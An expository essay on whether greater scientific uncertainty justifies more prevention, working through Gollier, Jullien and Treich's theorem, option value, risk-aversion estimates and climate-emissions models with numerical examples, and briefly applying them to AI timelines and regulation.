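# Does greater scientific uncertainty justify stronger prevention? Gollier's result and forecasts of AI capability

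## Precaution, learning and irreversible choices

The precautionary principle is a rule of environmental and health policy that lets governments act against a serious threat before scientists have settled how large it is. It entered international agreements in the 1980s, and many countries have since adopted versions of it in national law. The principle raises a question that also applies far outside environmental policy. If experts cannot say how dangerous something will be, is that a reason to act now or to wait?

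Common sense supports both answers. Early action can avert harm that nobody could later undo. Delay lets a government fit its response to the facts and avoid spending heavily on a danger that turns out to be imaginary. The economists Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, made the question precise by comparing two economies that face the same risk today. In one, researchers will report new evidence about the risk before the next decision, while in the other no new evidence will arrive. They asked which economy should do more prevention now, where prevention means any costly step that lowers future harm, either by holding back a risky activity or by preparing for it. The answer depends largely on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier (2001), in *Should we beware of the Precautionary Principle?*, pointed out that the precautionary principle contradicts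 the widely accepted advice to look before you leap.

### The Rio wording

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone "cost-effective" action to protect the environment.

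*Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (Henry and Henry, 2002) describes this text as a compromise between a stronger formulation from a 1990 conference at The Hague and the position of the United States, which held that expensive measures were unacceptable without clear evidence that human activity caused the greenhouse effect. This is why the text mentions cost and refers to a "precautionary approach" instead of a principle.

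The declaration sets no threshold for "serious" and does not specify how much evidence, short of certainty, is enough. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, observes that it also does not specify who must prove what. Kaivanto adds that "cost-effective" can mean either that a measure's benefits exceed its costs or that it achieves a good deal of protection for each unit of money. The precautionary principle has more than twenty definitions, some far stricter than the declaration's. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

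Principle 15 is also weaker than many people take it to be. It removes one excuse for delay. It does not imply that a society should prevent more when its scientists are less sure, and that is the claim Gollier and his co-authors set out to examine. (They misquote the text as "serious and irreversible". The original "or" covers damage that is grave but repairable, which matters because some arguments for precaution work only where the damage is permanent.)

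### Wide uncertainty and expected learning

"More uncertainty" can mean that beliefs are widely spread now, or that they will probably change a lot as evidence comes in. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose two people each put the chance of rain at 50 per cent, but only one will hear a weather report before leaving home. They have the same present spread, meaning the width of today's probability distribution, but the person who will hear the report has more expected learning, meaning that this person expects to revise the estimate further before deciding.

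Suppose the report is right four times in five, on wet and dry days alike. A forecast of rain then raises the listener's probability of rain from 50 per cent to 80, and a forecast of dry weather lowers it to 20. The two forecasts are equally likely, so the average is still 50. A report that was right nineteen times in twenty would move the probability to 95 or 5, which also average 50. Economists call the more accurate report a better information structure. It makes later beliefs more dispersed without changing today's belief.

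Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, combines the starting belief with new evidence. In a dry season, with rain on 10 days in 100, the report that is right four times in five predicts rain on 8 of the 10 wet days and 18 of the 90 dry ones. Only 8 of its 26 warnings come true, so a warning raises the listener's belief in rain from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, well short of the report's 80 per cent accuracy.

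The variance of today's belief equals the variance that the evidence will remove on average plus the variance that will remain. For a 50 per cent chance of rain, the total is 0.25, of which the report that is right four times in five removes 0.09 and leaves 0.16. Present spread therefore limits how much someone can expect to learn, but does not guarantee that they will learn anything. Someone can be deeply unsure about a question and have every reason to expect to be just as unsure in ten years.

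The theorem of Gollier and colleagues concerns expected learning. It compares two economies that start with the same beliefs about the risk, and Gollier and colleagues write that "only the experts differ". Treich also defines uncertainty in terms of learning, as a risk whose perception will change over time.

Henry and Henry object that this misreads the principle. They argue that the treaties address missing knowledge, whether or not research will later supply it, and that this may leave people unable to settle on a single set of probabilities, a condition economists call ambiguity. Their reading of the word "uncertainty" is plausible. But Principle 15 is about postponement, and people usually postpone a costly measure because they hope to know more later, so a theory of the principle needs to account for learning.

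### Risk aversion and prudence

A risk-averse person prefers a sure 100 to a coin toss between 50 and 150, which has the same average, because an extra unit of consumption is worth less to someone who already has plenty. Relative risk aversion, written γ, measures how fast that worth falls. Doubling consumption halves the value of one more unit if γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2. Someone with γ = 1 would swap the coin toss for a sure 87.

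Prudence, as the economist Miles Kimball defined it in 1990, is the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. Suppose a person with γ = 1 earns 100 this year and will earn 100 next year, with no interest on savings. The best plan is to save nothing. If next year's income is instead equally likely to be 50 or 150, the best plan is to save about 11. The risk raises the value of an extra unit of income next year from 1/100 to 1/75, the average of 1/50 and 1/150, because the extra unit is so valuable if income turns out to be low.

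Risk aversion alone would not produce this saving. If utility is quadratic, the value of an extra unit of consumption falls in a straight line as consumption rises. The higher value in the bad year and the lower value in the good year then cancel, so a person who dislikes the gamble still saves nothing extra. The person saves more only if the value falls steeply at first and then flattens out, which means the utility function has a positive third derivative. Prudence matters for prevention because cutting back a risky activity today is like saving, since it gives up something now to reduce exposure later. The theorem's central condition compares the strength of prudence with that of risk aversion.

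### Option value

An older argument for caution depends on neither attitude. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied projects with uncertain environmental costs in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Both papers identified a common error in cost-benefit analysis. A planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their average, and ignores the prospect of learning more, will approve irreversible projects too often.

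In a simple example, a project yields 1 now and either +3 or −4 later, with equal probability, and cannot be stopped once begun. The planner is risk-neutral and so considers only the average payoff. Waiting gives up the immediate 1 but leaves the planner free to decide in the second period whether to start the project.

| | No news before the second period | Truth known before the second period |
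|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 1 + ½(3) + ½(−4) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | ½(3) + ½(0) = 1.5 |

If no new information will arrive, a planner who waits faces an average second-period payoff of −0.5, never starts the project, and gets 0. Going ahead at once is worth 0.5, so it is the better choice. But if the planner will learn the truth in time, waiting is worth 1.5 and becomes the better choice, because the planner can start the project in the good case and skip it in the bad one.

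The present spread is the same in both columns. If it widens to +5 or −6 with the same average and no news will come, going ahead is still worth 0.5 and waiting is still worth 0. If news will come, the value of waiting rises to 2.5. A wider spread therefore matters to this planner only if news will resolve the uncertainty.

Irreversibility is just as necessary. If the planner could cancel the project for free on hearing bad news, going ahead would be worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and there would be no reason to wait. The evidence must also be reliable enough. When the project can't be cancelled and the evidence is right four times in five, waiting is worth 0.8, which is still more than going ahead. If the evidence is right only seven times in ten, waiting is worth 0.45, which is less than going ahead. The two options are worth the same when the evidence is right five times in seven.

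Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, work through a model of this kind and show which numbers determine the choice. The +3 doesn't affect it, because the planner collects that gain either way. The planner therefore weighs the immediate gain of 1 against an even chance of losing 4, an average loss of 2. If the immediate gain were more than 2, the planner should go ahead at once, even though the project is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility lowers a project's net benefit, not that it rules the project out.

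Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes two ways economists measure it. The quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is what learning adds for a planner who waits, here 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. The version that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment is the net gain over the best choice available to someone who must decide now or never, here 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two are equivalent, but they differ in this example. Fisher was right about the properties that matter most for policy, which are that option value is never negative and does not depend on risk aversion.

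The prospect of learning favours prevention only where the risky activity is the irreversible step, and prevention can be irreversible too. In Treich's numerical example, an investment costs 500, returns 200 at once, and a period later is worth either 1,000 or nothing, with interest at 10 per cent. Investing now is worth about 155 and waiting about 227, so waiting is better in this example. That is the precautionary choice if the investment is a factory that may poison a river, but if it is a flood barrier, waiting means delaying protection.

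The value of waiting also depends on how the planner learns. In the example, information arrives with time. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with learning that comes only from the development itself, as when an oil company must drill exploratory wells to find out what lies offshore. If nobody can discover the truth without starting the project, waiting is worth 0 again and going ahead is the better choice. A pilot may do better still. Suppose that building a tenth of the project reveals everything. The planner earns 0.1, expands in the good case, and bears a tenth of the loss in the bad case: 0.1 + ½(3) − ½(0.4) = 1.4. Fisher and Hanemann thought learning that depends on development was less common in environmental policy, where the unknown is usually the value of what a project would destroy, and separate research can establish that.

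In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich (2008) count this irreversibility effect as one of three effects that may support the principle. The others are aversion to ambiguity and the precautionary effect, which comes from prudence and operates even when every choice is reversible.

### AI timelines, takeoff speed and prevention

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, such as the ability to do any job that a person can do at a computer. Two forecasters who name different dates may have different levels in mind. A careful timeline is a probability distribution over dates. Its spread reflects the forecaster's current uncertainty, and the forecaster may or may not expect the distribution to change much in the next few years. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI passes from one stated high level to a much higher one, for instance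 from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing them. Whether advanced AI arrives soon or late, takeoff could last months or decades. A fast takeoff would leave little time between the evidence and the decisions that depend on it.

Prevention in this field could mean slowing development by pausing or limiting the training of new systems. It could mean safety research, which seeks ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to detect when they do not. It could also mean setting up institutions in advance, such as inspectorates or agreements between states. These measures differ in how reversible they are. Governments can lift a pause, but the benefits lost in the meantime cannot be recovered. Money spent on research is also gone, but the knowledge remains. An inspectorate may take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of danger may not have inspectors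 ready when the proof arrives.

Slower development gives researchers time to find a system's dangers if outside research can reveal them, but delay by itself reveals little if the dangers appear only when people build and use the system. Kaivanto discusses a middle course, the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test an AI product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale. This is the pilot from the example above, and its value depends on the harm staying as small as the trial. A one-tenth pilot that exposed the planner to the whole loss of 4 would be worth 0.1 + 1.5 − 2 = −0.4, which is worse than never starting.

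## The original model of a possibly toxic product

Gollier and colleagues model a society that consumes a free product that may be toxic. People consume c1 units in the first period and c2 in the second. A fraction δ of c1 stays in their bodies or surroundings, so the final stock is δc1 + c2. Each unit of that stock causes damage equivalent to losing x units of consumption, all of it borne in the second period. Nobody knows x at the start. Researchers report evidence about x between the two periods, and society then chooses c2.

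Asbestos fits this description, since the risk of disease seems to grow with the length of exposure. So does carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere for about a century. Prevention in the model means a lower c1, and society chooses c1 to maximise

u(c1) + E[v(c2 − x(δc1 + c2))].

Here u and v measure people's satisfaction from consumption in each period, E is the average over everything still unknown, and c2 is the best choice given the evidence. The evidence arrives whatever c1 is, so cutting back doesn't affect the pace of research.

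The prospect of evidence has two opposing effects on c1. The wealth effect raises c1 because a society that can adjust its later consumption to the evidence will be better off on average, so people have less reason to sacrifice now. But that society will also consume a lot of the product after good news and little after bad news, which makes its future more variable and gives prudent people a reason to hold back today. This is the precautionary effect, and it lowers c1. The theorem establishes which effect is stronger.

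### Epstein's lemma

In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein found the general test for whether better information lowers or raises c1. It depends on how much future satisfaction society loses by consuming one more unit now. This loss varies with what people will believe about x when they choose c2. By Epstein's lemma, better information lowers c1 if the loss is a convex function of those later beliefs, and raises c1 if it is concave.

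A function is convex if its average over two beliefs is at least as high as its value at the belief halfway between them. Suppose people now put the chance of mild harm at 50 per cent, and evidence will move it to 70 or 30. If the marginal cost is convex, its average over 70 and 30 is higher than its value at 50. People who expect the evidence therefore expect a higher marginal cost from early consumption, and they consume less. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the field by Courbage, Rey and Treich, describes better information as a mean-preserving spread of later beliefs, since it disperses them around an unchanged average. The lemma therefore treats better information in the same way as the standard theory of risk treats a riskier gamble.

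Future satisfaction is always convex in beliefs, which means that information never hurts someone who is free to ignore it. But the marginal cost is a derivative of future satisfaction, and that derivative need not be convex in beliefs. Courbage and colleagues note that turning the lemma into a condition on people's preferences is difficult and sometimes impossible.

De Lara and Gilotte (2010), in *Precautionary effect and variations of the value of information*, use what they call the second-period value of information, which is how much the evidence will improve the later decision, given the c1 that society has already chosen. If this value shrinks as c1 grows, people who expect evidence have a reason to keep c1 low.

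### A short proof for power utility

Power utility makes the proof short. The satisfaction from consuming a total of y is y^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of y when γ = 1, where γ is relative risk aversion. Suppose people have 100 units of other consumption in each period.

The final stock is C = δc1 + c2, and z = 1 − x. One more unit of the product in the second period gives one unit of consumption and causes x units of damage, so z is the net gain from adding a unit to the stock. Total consumption in the second period is then 100 − δc1 + zC.

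An investor with wealth w = 100 − δc1 who puts an amount C into a risky asset that returns z per unit faces the same problem. Early consumption reduces this wealth because each unit consumed early leaves δ units of residue, so people must consume δ units less later to keep the final stock at a given level.

An investor with power utility puts the same fraction of wealth into the asset whether rich or poor. Call that fraction k. Second-period consumption is w(1 + zk), and expected satisfaction is

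w^(1−γ) · B/(1−γ), where B is the best attainable value of E(1 + zk)^(1−γ).

Differentiating with respect to c1 gives the marginal cost of early consumption:

δ · w^(−γ) · B.

Beliefs about x affect only B, and c1 affects only w. By Epstein's lemma, everything depends on whether B is convex in beliefs.

For any fixed k, the expectation E(1 + zk)^(1−γ) is an average weighted by the probabilities, so it is linear in beliefs. Society's objective divides this expectation by 1 − γ, so society maximizes the expectation if γ is below 1 and minimizes it if γ is above 1. When γ is below 1, B is the maximum of a family of linear functions and so is convex. Better information therefore raises B on average, and c1 falls. When γ is above 1, B is the minimum of a family of linear functions and so is concave. Better information then lowers B on average, and c1 rises. At γ = 1 the marginal cost is δ/w, which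 does not depend on beliefs, so the prospect of information makes no difference.

In the investor's terms, evidence makes each unit of wealth more productive. This is a reason to carry more wealth into the second period, but also a reason to carry less, since the same standard of living will require less wealth. The first reason is stronger when γ is below 1. The second-period value of information leads to the same conclusion. When γ is below 1, the gain from the evidence is proportional to a positive power of w, so early consumption reduces it. When γ is above 1, the gain is larger when w is small, because information helps most when people have little to fall back on.

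### Prudence at least twice risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues prove the result for a broader family of preferences. Absolute risk aversion, A, is −v″/v′, and its reciprocal is called risk tolerance. In the hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA) family, risk tolerance changes linearly with consumption. The family's parameter, γ, equals relative risk aversion under power utility. Within this family, better information lowers early consumption if γ is between 0 and 1 and raises it if γ is above 1 or negative (Proposition 1). Two other common assumptions therefore imply less precaution, because better information raises early consumption under both. Exponential utility, under which wealth does not affect people's attitude to a given gamble, corresponds to an infinite γ. Quadratic utility, which involves no prudence, corresponds to γ = −1.

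An equivalent condition uses absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″. Better information lowers early consumption when P is at least 2A. Under power utility, A is γ/y and P is (γ + 1)/y, so the condition again reduces to γ ≤ 1. It holds at γ = 0.5, where prudence is three times risk aversion, but not at γ = 2, where it is one and a half times.

The factor of two comes from an approximation that Gollier and colleagues use for small risks. Let M be the squared average of z divided by the average of z². It is near 0 when gains and losses from the product almost balance and near 1 when one of them clearly dominates. The marginal cost of early consumption is then roughly

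δ · v′(w) · [1 − M + M · P/(2A)].

The term −M is the wealth effect. When people can clearly tell whether a product is good or bad, they are better off in the future, so an extra unit of wealth is worth less to them. The last term is the precautionary effect. People respond more strongly when the case is clear, so their future consumption varies more, and because they are prudent, this raises the value of extra wealth. The 2 comes from the ½ in the second-order term of a Taylor expansion. Since M is convex in beliefs, better information always raises it on average. The two effects cancel exactly when P = 2A.

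Most economists accept the weaker condition that P is at least A, which means that people become more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer, but this is not enough to justify stronger prevention. A society with γ = 2 meets it and is prudent by any ordinary standard, yet should consume more of the suspect product if it expects researchers to report their findings.

Proposition 2 narrows the result further by showing that, for any preferences outside the HARA family, better information lowers early consumption in some cases and raises it in others. Gollier and colleagues begin their proof with two possible messages after which society would choose the same final stock, so the news is useless. They then slightly change the scale of the damage after each message. For information to have the same sign of effect in every case, no such change may produce the opposite effect, and this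 requires risk tolerance to be linear. Attitudes to risk are therefore not enough to justify precaution in general, because the nature of the risk also matters.

The condition on prudence is enough even outside the HARA family for two kinds of risk. Proposition 3 covers small risks, for which the approximation above is accurate. Proposition 4 covers risks where the damage can take only two values, such as a product that is either harmless or harmful to a known degree. Many real questions have this form at first, but if a regulator is also unsure how harmful the product would be, the damage can take more than two values.

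De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, explains why the HARA family is special. In this model, the shape of the marginal cost is predictable if stretching and shifting consumption multiplies marginal utility by a constant. HARA preferences have this property, so the later decision after high early consumption is a rescaled copy of the decision after low early consumption. The proof for power utility used this to separate w from B. De Lara applies the same approach to several other models of learning and concludes that only a "restricted class" of preferences gives precaution for every possible signal.

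### The numerical example

Gollier and colleagues illustrate the theorem with δ = 0.9 and damage x that is initially equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.15. Each unit of final stock therefore brings a net gain of 0.2 or a net loss of 0.15. The strongest evidence they consider changes the probability of the lower damage from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3.

At the best c1, the satisfaction from one more unit now equals its expected marginal cost:

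(100 + c1)^(−γ) = δ · (100 − δc1)^(−γ) · E(B).

For γ = 0.5, B is 1.010 if no evidence will arrive. If evidence will arrive, B is 1.141 after good news and 1.033 after bad news, an average of 1.087. This increase of less than 8 per cent in the marginal cost cuts early consumption from 10.0 to 2.3. For γ = 2, evidence lowers B from 0.995 to an average of 0.954, and early consumption rises from 2.9 to 4.0.

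| Early consumption, c1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 10.0 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| News, and people can remove the residue | 2.3 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| News, and people cannot remove the residue | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

(Gollier and colleagues give the fall for γ = 0.5 as "from 10 to 4". Their equations produce 4.0 for slightly weaker evidence, which moves the probability to 0.675 or 0.325. The theorem is unaffected.)

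Both effects appear when γ = 0.5. Without news, second-period consumption will be either 1.33 or 0.75 times w, with an average of 1.04. With news, the average rises to 1.31, which is the wealth effect, but outcomes range from 0.21 to 2.05 times w because people bet heavily on evidence that is wrong three times in ten. People with γ = 0.5 take large risks, and their prudence is high relative to their risk aversion, so the greater variability outweighs the higher average.

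The last row of the table adds irreversibility. In the second row, people who hear bad news can choose a negative c2, meaning that they pay to remove residue from the first period. They would want to because the expected damage is then 1.045 per unit, more than the unit is worth. If removal is impossible, they can have less residue later only by consuming less now, which adds an option value to restraint.

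When γ = 1, better information alone does not change early consumption, so the fall from 5.6 to 4.3 is due to irreversibility. When γ = 0.5, better information already reduces early consumption, and irreversibility reduces it further. Proposition 5 shows more generally that better information still lowers early consumption when the residue is permanent, provided that prudence is at least twice risk aversion and either the preferences are HARA or the risk is small or two-valued.

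For γ = 2 the two effects conflict. Irreversibility lowers early consumption from 4.0 to 3.1, which is still above the 2.9 people would choose if they expected no news. Gollier and colleagues find no general rule for this case. As the evidence becomes more accurate, early consumption falls over part of the range and rises over another. So even when the damage is permanent, the prospect of learning does not always favour lower early consumption.

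The example has a limitation for large discoveries. If people learned for certain that x was 0.8, every unit of the product would bring a net gain of 0.2, so they would want an unlimited amount. Gollier and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a best choice always exists, and the evidence in their example leaves people well short of certainty. A model of decisive evidence would need to cap how much of the product people can use.

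### A wider spread with no news

The formula for the marginal cost also shows how early consumption changes when the present spread increases and no new evidence will arrive. Suppose the net gain z is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.25, instead of 0.2 or −0.15. The average is still 0.025, but the possible gain and loss are both larger. Early consumption rises from 10.0 to 10.7 for γ = 0.5 and falls from 2.91 to 2.83 for γ = 2.

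In both cases the change is in the opposite direction to the effect of evidence, and this holds for power utility in general. For a fixed k, (1 + zk)^(1−γ) curves downwards in z if γ is below 1, so a wider spread of z lowers its average and therefore lowers B. If γ is above 1, it curves upwards, and a wider spread raises B. In the investor's terms, evidence improves the opportunities of the second period, while extra risk without evidence makes them worse, so people respond to the two in opposite ways.

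"More uncertainty" therefore has no single effect in this model, even once γ is known. Suppose γ = 2 and scientists find that the range of possible damage is wider than they had thought. If they don't expect to narrow it, people should consume slightly less of the product now. If results from a large study are due before the next decision, people should consume more now than they would without the study. With the wider range and evidence as accurate as before, early consumption is 3.95, compared with 2.83 if no evidence is coming.

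The wider spread has a small effect here because people can protect themselves later. Early consumption for γ = 2 never falls below about 2.78, however wide the spread becomes, because people who fear the product can stop using it in the second period and pay to remove what is left. If they cannot remove it, a wide enough spread drives early consumption towards zero for any γ, because the worst case would otherwise take everything people have. Permanent damage can therefore justify restraint even when nobody expects to learn anything, if the worst case is bad enough.

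### Estimates of risk aversion

Whether the theorem supports precaution depends on whether γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues could say little about this in 2000. They reported econometric estimates from 0.1 to 100, and said that explaining the historical gap between the returns on shares and bonds would take a γ of around 30.

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, have since collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how consumption moves with asset returns. They found strong publication bias, a tendency of researchers and journals to favour large, statistically significant results. After correction, the average is about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The working-paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), reports uncorrected averages of 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. Modellers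 most often assume a value of 10.

The economics estimates leave the question less open than their average of 1 suggests, even though 1 is exactly the point at which news has no effect. Under power utility, γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike having more consumption in one period than in another. The studies in this meta-analysis separate the two. The second attitude is measured by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is high when people readily move consumption from one period to another. Power utility with γ = 1 implies an elasticity of 1, but Elminejad and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Havranek that puts it at about 1/3. They therefore warn against reading their average as support for logarithmic utility.

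Once attitudes to risk and to variation in consumption over time are separated, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, determines whether the prospect of news makes people consume more or less of the toxic product early. Let μ be the certain amount per unit of wealth that people value as highly as their best gamble in the second period. The marginal cost of early consumption is then δ · w^(−1/ψ) · μ^(1−1/ψ). News raises μ regardless of people's attitude to risk, because they can always ignore it. A higher μ raises the marginal cost only if ψ is above 1. When ψ is 1/3, a higher μ lowers the marginal cost, so the prospect of news makes people consume more of the product early, as it does under power utility with γ = 3.

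On this evidence, the precautionary effect by itself probably does not justify stronger prevention when researchers are expected to report. Gollier's later assessments are similar. In 2001 he concluded that the precautionary principle sometimes gives good advice and sometimes bad, and recommended a cost-benefit analysis in each case that takes account of future learning. *Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) accepts that irreversibility favours keeping options open, but says the general prescription "has a weak economic basis" because other effects can outweigh it.

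### Learning from losses

The theorem assumes that people learn from researchers. They may also learn from the harm itself, and then the condition reverses. *Optimal prevention of unknown risks* (Gollier, 2002) models a recurring loss whose probability nobody knows. Each period, people decide how much to spend on reducing the loss, see whether it occurs, and raise or lower their estimate of its probability accordingly. They should spend more on prevention at the start than people who face the same average probability but know it for certain, if prudence is less than twice risk aversion. Under power utility, this means a γ above 1.

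The reversal comes from the timing of bad news. A loss makes people poorer and, at the same time, leads them to expect more losses. If the wealth effect is stronger than the precautionary effect, this worse outlook makes each remaining unit of wealth more valuable when people have fewer of them. The first loss then does more harm than its direct cost, so it is worth paying more to reduce it. In the model of the toxic product, the news is unrelated to any earlier loss and improves the future on average, so the same wealth effect weakens the case for prevention.

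Gollier's simulations suggest that the effect can be large. With γ = 2, each dollar of prevention avoids two dollars of loss if the loss occurs. If the annual probability of a loss is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent, people leave themselves exposed to a loss equal to 97 per cent of their wealth (including future income), slightly less than the 104 per cent they accept when they know that the probability is 5.5 per cent. But if the probability is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 1 per cent, they behave almost as if it were certain to be 50 per cent, accepting an exposure of only 4.5 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent when they know that it is 25.5 per cent.

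Gollier considered γ above 1 well supported, so he presented this result as a strong argument for precaution. He also thought that people usually learn more from losses than from laboratory research. In the mad cow disease crisis, for example, the main source of information was the number of people in Britain who fell ill, while scientists made little progress in understanding how the disease worked.

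The argument requires losses to be visible soon after people take the risk. Gollier acknowledged that this is not true of mad cow disease or climate change, where the damage appears many years later. His model also leaves out accumulation, which was central to the earlier model, so past exposure does not increase the present risk. For a society with γ = 2, the two models together imply that the source of the information matters as much as the amount. Expecting a research report justifies less prevention now, while expecting to learn from early losses justifies more.

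### Effort that lowers the chance of harm

Consuming less of a toxic product reduces the size of the eventual damage, whereas other kinds of prevention reduce its probability. Economists call the first self-insurance and the second self-protection. Courbage and colleagues give the examples of a sprinkler system, which limits what a fire destroys, and a stronger door, which makes a burglary less likely.

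The distinction matters because self-protection does not reliably reduce risk. Someone who pays for a stronger door and is burgled anyway ends up worse off than if they had not bought it. More risk-averse people therefore do not always buy more self-protection, although they always buy more self-insurance. Courbage and colleagues report a result by Louis Eeckhoudt and Gollier that, when the chance of a loss is around one half, a prudent person puts less effort into avoiding it than a risk-neutral person does, because the prudent person prefers to keep the money in reserve. Mario Menegatti later showed that this reverses if the effort comes a period before the possible loss, because a prudent person wants to spend in a safe period to improve the prospects of a risky one.

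Treich's doctoral thesis, *The role of scientific uncertainty in decision making* (1999), examines how expected learning affects self-protection. It finds that the precautionary principle is hard to justify if it means that people should put more effort into self-protection today because they will know more later. One chapter shows that rational, well-informed patients take fewer preventive measures when they expect diagnosis to improve.

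A simple example shows one way this can happen. Suppose an illness costs a patient 100 if doctors find it late and 40 if they find it early, and a preventive treatment that costs 6 lowers the chance of falling ill from 30 to 20 per cent. If doctors will find the illness late, the treatment saves 10 on average and is worth buying. If a new test will let them find it early, the treatment saves only 4 and the patient should decline it. The test has made the illness less costly, so avoiding it is worth less. This conclusion depends on doctors being able to respond effectively when they find the illness early. If they could do nothing about it, the illness would still cost 100 and the preventive treatment would be as valuable as before.

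## Carbon emissions and the wait for better climate science

Climate change resembles the toxic product in the original model, and researchers expect to understand its damage better in time. In the 1990s some economists argued that this prospect was itself a reason to cut emissions sooner, because nobody could remove gas already in the air. Other economists then tested the argument in models of global warming and found that it often fails.

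### Emissions that stay and money that is gone

Waiting and acting both have permanent consequences. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998) cites an estimate that 13 to 18 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emit will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years. If climate change turns out to be severe, governments will regret having allowed those emissions. But cutting emissions (abatement) requires equipment that has few other uses, so if climate change turns out to be mild, the money spent on that equipment is lost. Money spent on regulating AI could be lost in the same way.

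Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed these two irreversibilities against each other. A planner who expects to learn more about climate damage has reason to emit less now, in case the damage proves severe, but also to invest less in abatement now, in case it proves mild. The planner can't do both, because emitting less requires that investment.

The option-value argument for early cuts fails here because the permanence of emissions constrains a planner less often than the permanence of investment in abatement. Permanent emissions constrain the planner only if the news is so bad that the planner would want to remove more gas from the air than is emitted. After moderately bad news, the planner can just emit less from then on. Sunk investment in abatement constrains the planner after any news good enough to make that investment look excessive. In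 a numerical model that Narain and Fisher describe, Kolstad found that planners invest less when abatement capital is irreversible, but do not invest more when the stock of gas is irreversible.

Gollier and colleagues also thought it unlikely that society would ever want negative emissions. That judgement looks weaker now, because many scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C include a period later this century when the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits.

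### How later cuts replace earlier ones

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found a difficulty that remains even if abatement costs are fully recoverable. In the forest and dam problems that Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied, today's decision matters later only because it removes options. Today's emissions also do direct harm by adding to the stock of carbon in the atmosphere, and how much harm they do depends on later emissions.

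For example, suppose there are two periods, and emissions of e in either one bring a benefit of 10e − e²/2, so people would emit 10 in each period if there were no damage. Total emissions E cause damage of θE²/2, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The planner maximizes average benefit minus damage, so attitudes to risk play no part.

If no news is coming, the planner treats θ as 1 and emits 3.33 in each period, at which point one more unit does 6.67 of expected harm. If scientists will reveal θ before the second period, the planner would cut second-period emissions to 1.11 after bad news. That lowers total emissions, so the last unit emitted in the first period does less harm. It does no harm after good news. The expected harm from one more unit today therefore falls to 4.44, and the planner raises first-period emissions to 5.

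The table adds the two irreversibilities. If emissions are irreversible, second-period emissions cannot be negative. If abatement is irreversible, for example because a country has dismantled its coal plants, second-period emissions cannot exceed first-period emissions.

| First-period emissions | θ is 0 or 2 | θ is 0 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No news | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| News, everything reversible | 5.0 | 4.0 |
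| News, emissions irreversible | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| News, abatement irreversible | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| News, both irreversible | 6.0 | 3.3 |

If abatement is reversible, the permanence of emissions makes no difference when the worst case is moderate, because the planner does not want negative emissions even after bad news. When the worst case is severe, permanence lowers first-period emissions from 4.0 to 2.5, still well above the 1.4 the planner would choose if it expected no news. If abatement is irreversible, the planner emits more at the start and would want to remove some of the gas after bad news, so permanence matters even in the moderate case and lowers first-period emissions from 6.4 to 6.0.

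Ulph and Ulph proved that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of the conditions under which Epstein had shown that learning favours restraint. The example suggests that this is because the harm from an extra unit of emissions today is neither a concave nor a convex function of the planner's later estimate of θ. The function is concave as long as the planner still emits something in the second period, but it bends upwards at the estimate where second-period emissions reach zero, so Epstein's test is inconclusive.

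The argument for early restraint does hold if the planner would stop emitting in the second period even without news, perhaps because clean energy will be cheap by then. News can then only raise later emissions. That makes today's emissions at least as harmful as they would be without news, so the planner emits no more today, and usually less.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defend the irreversibility effect more broadly in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a planner facing a particular risk may still do more prevention when the condition fails. This is correct, and it is consistent with the theorem of Gollier and colleagues, which concerns every possible signal. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher also argue that real violations are unusual and arise when people are unwilling to shift consumption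 between periods. The example above counts against this, because its benefits simply add up over time and its emissions are irreversible, yet the planner still emits more when new information is coming.

### Learning in climate-economy models

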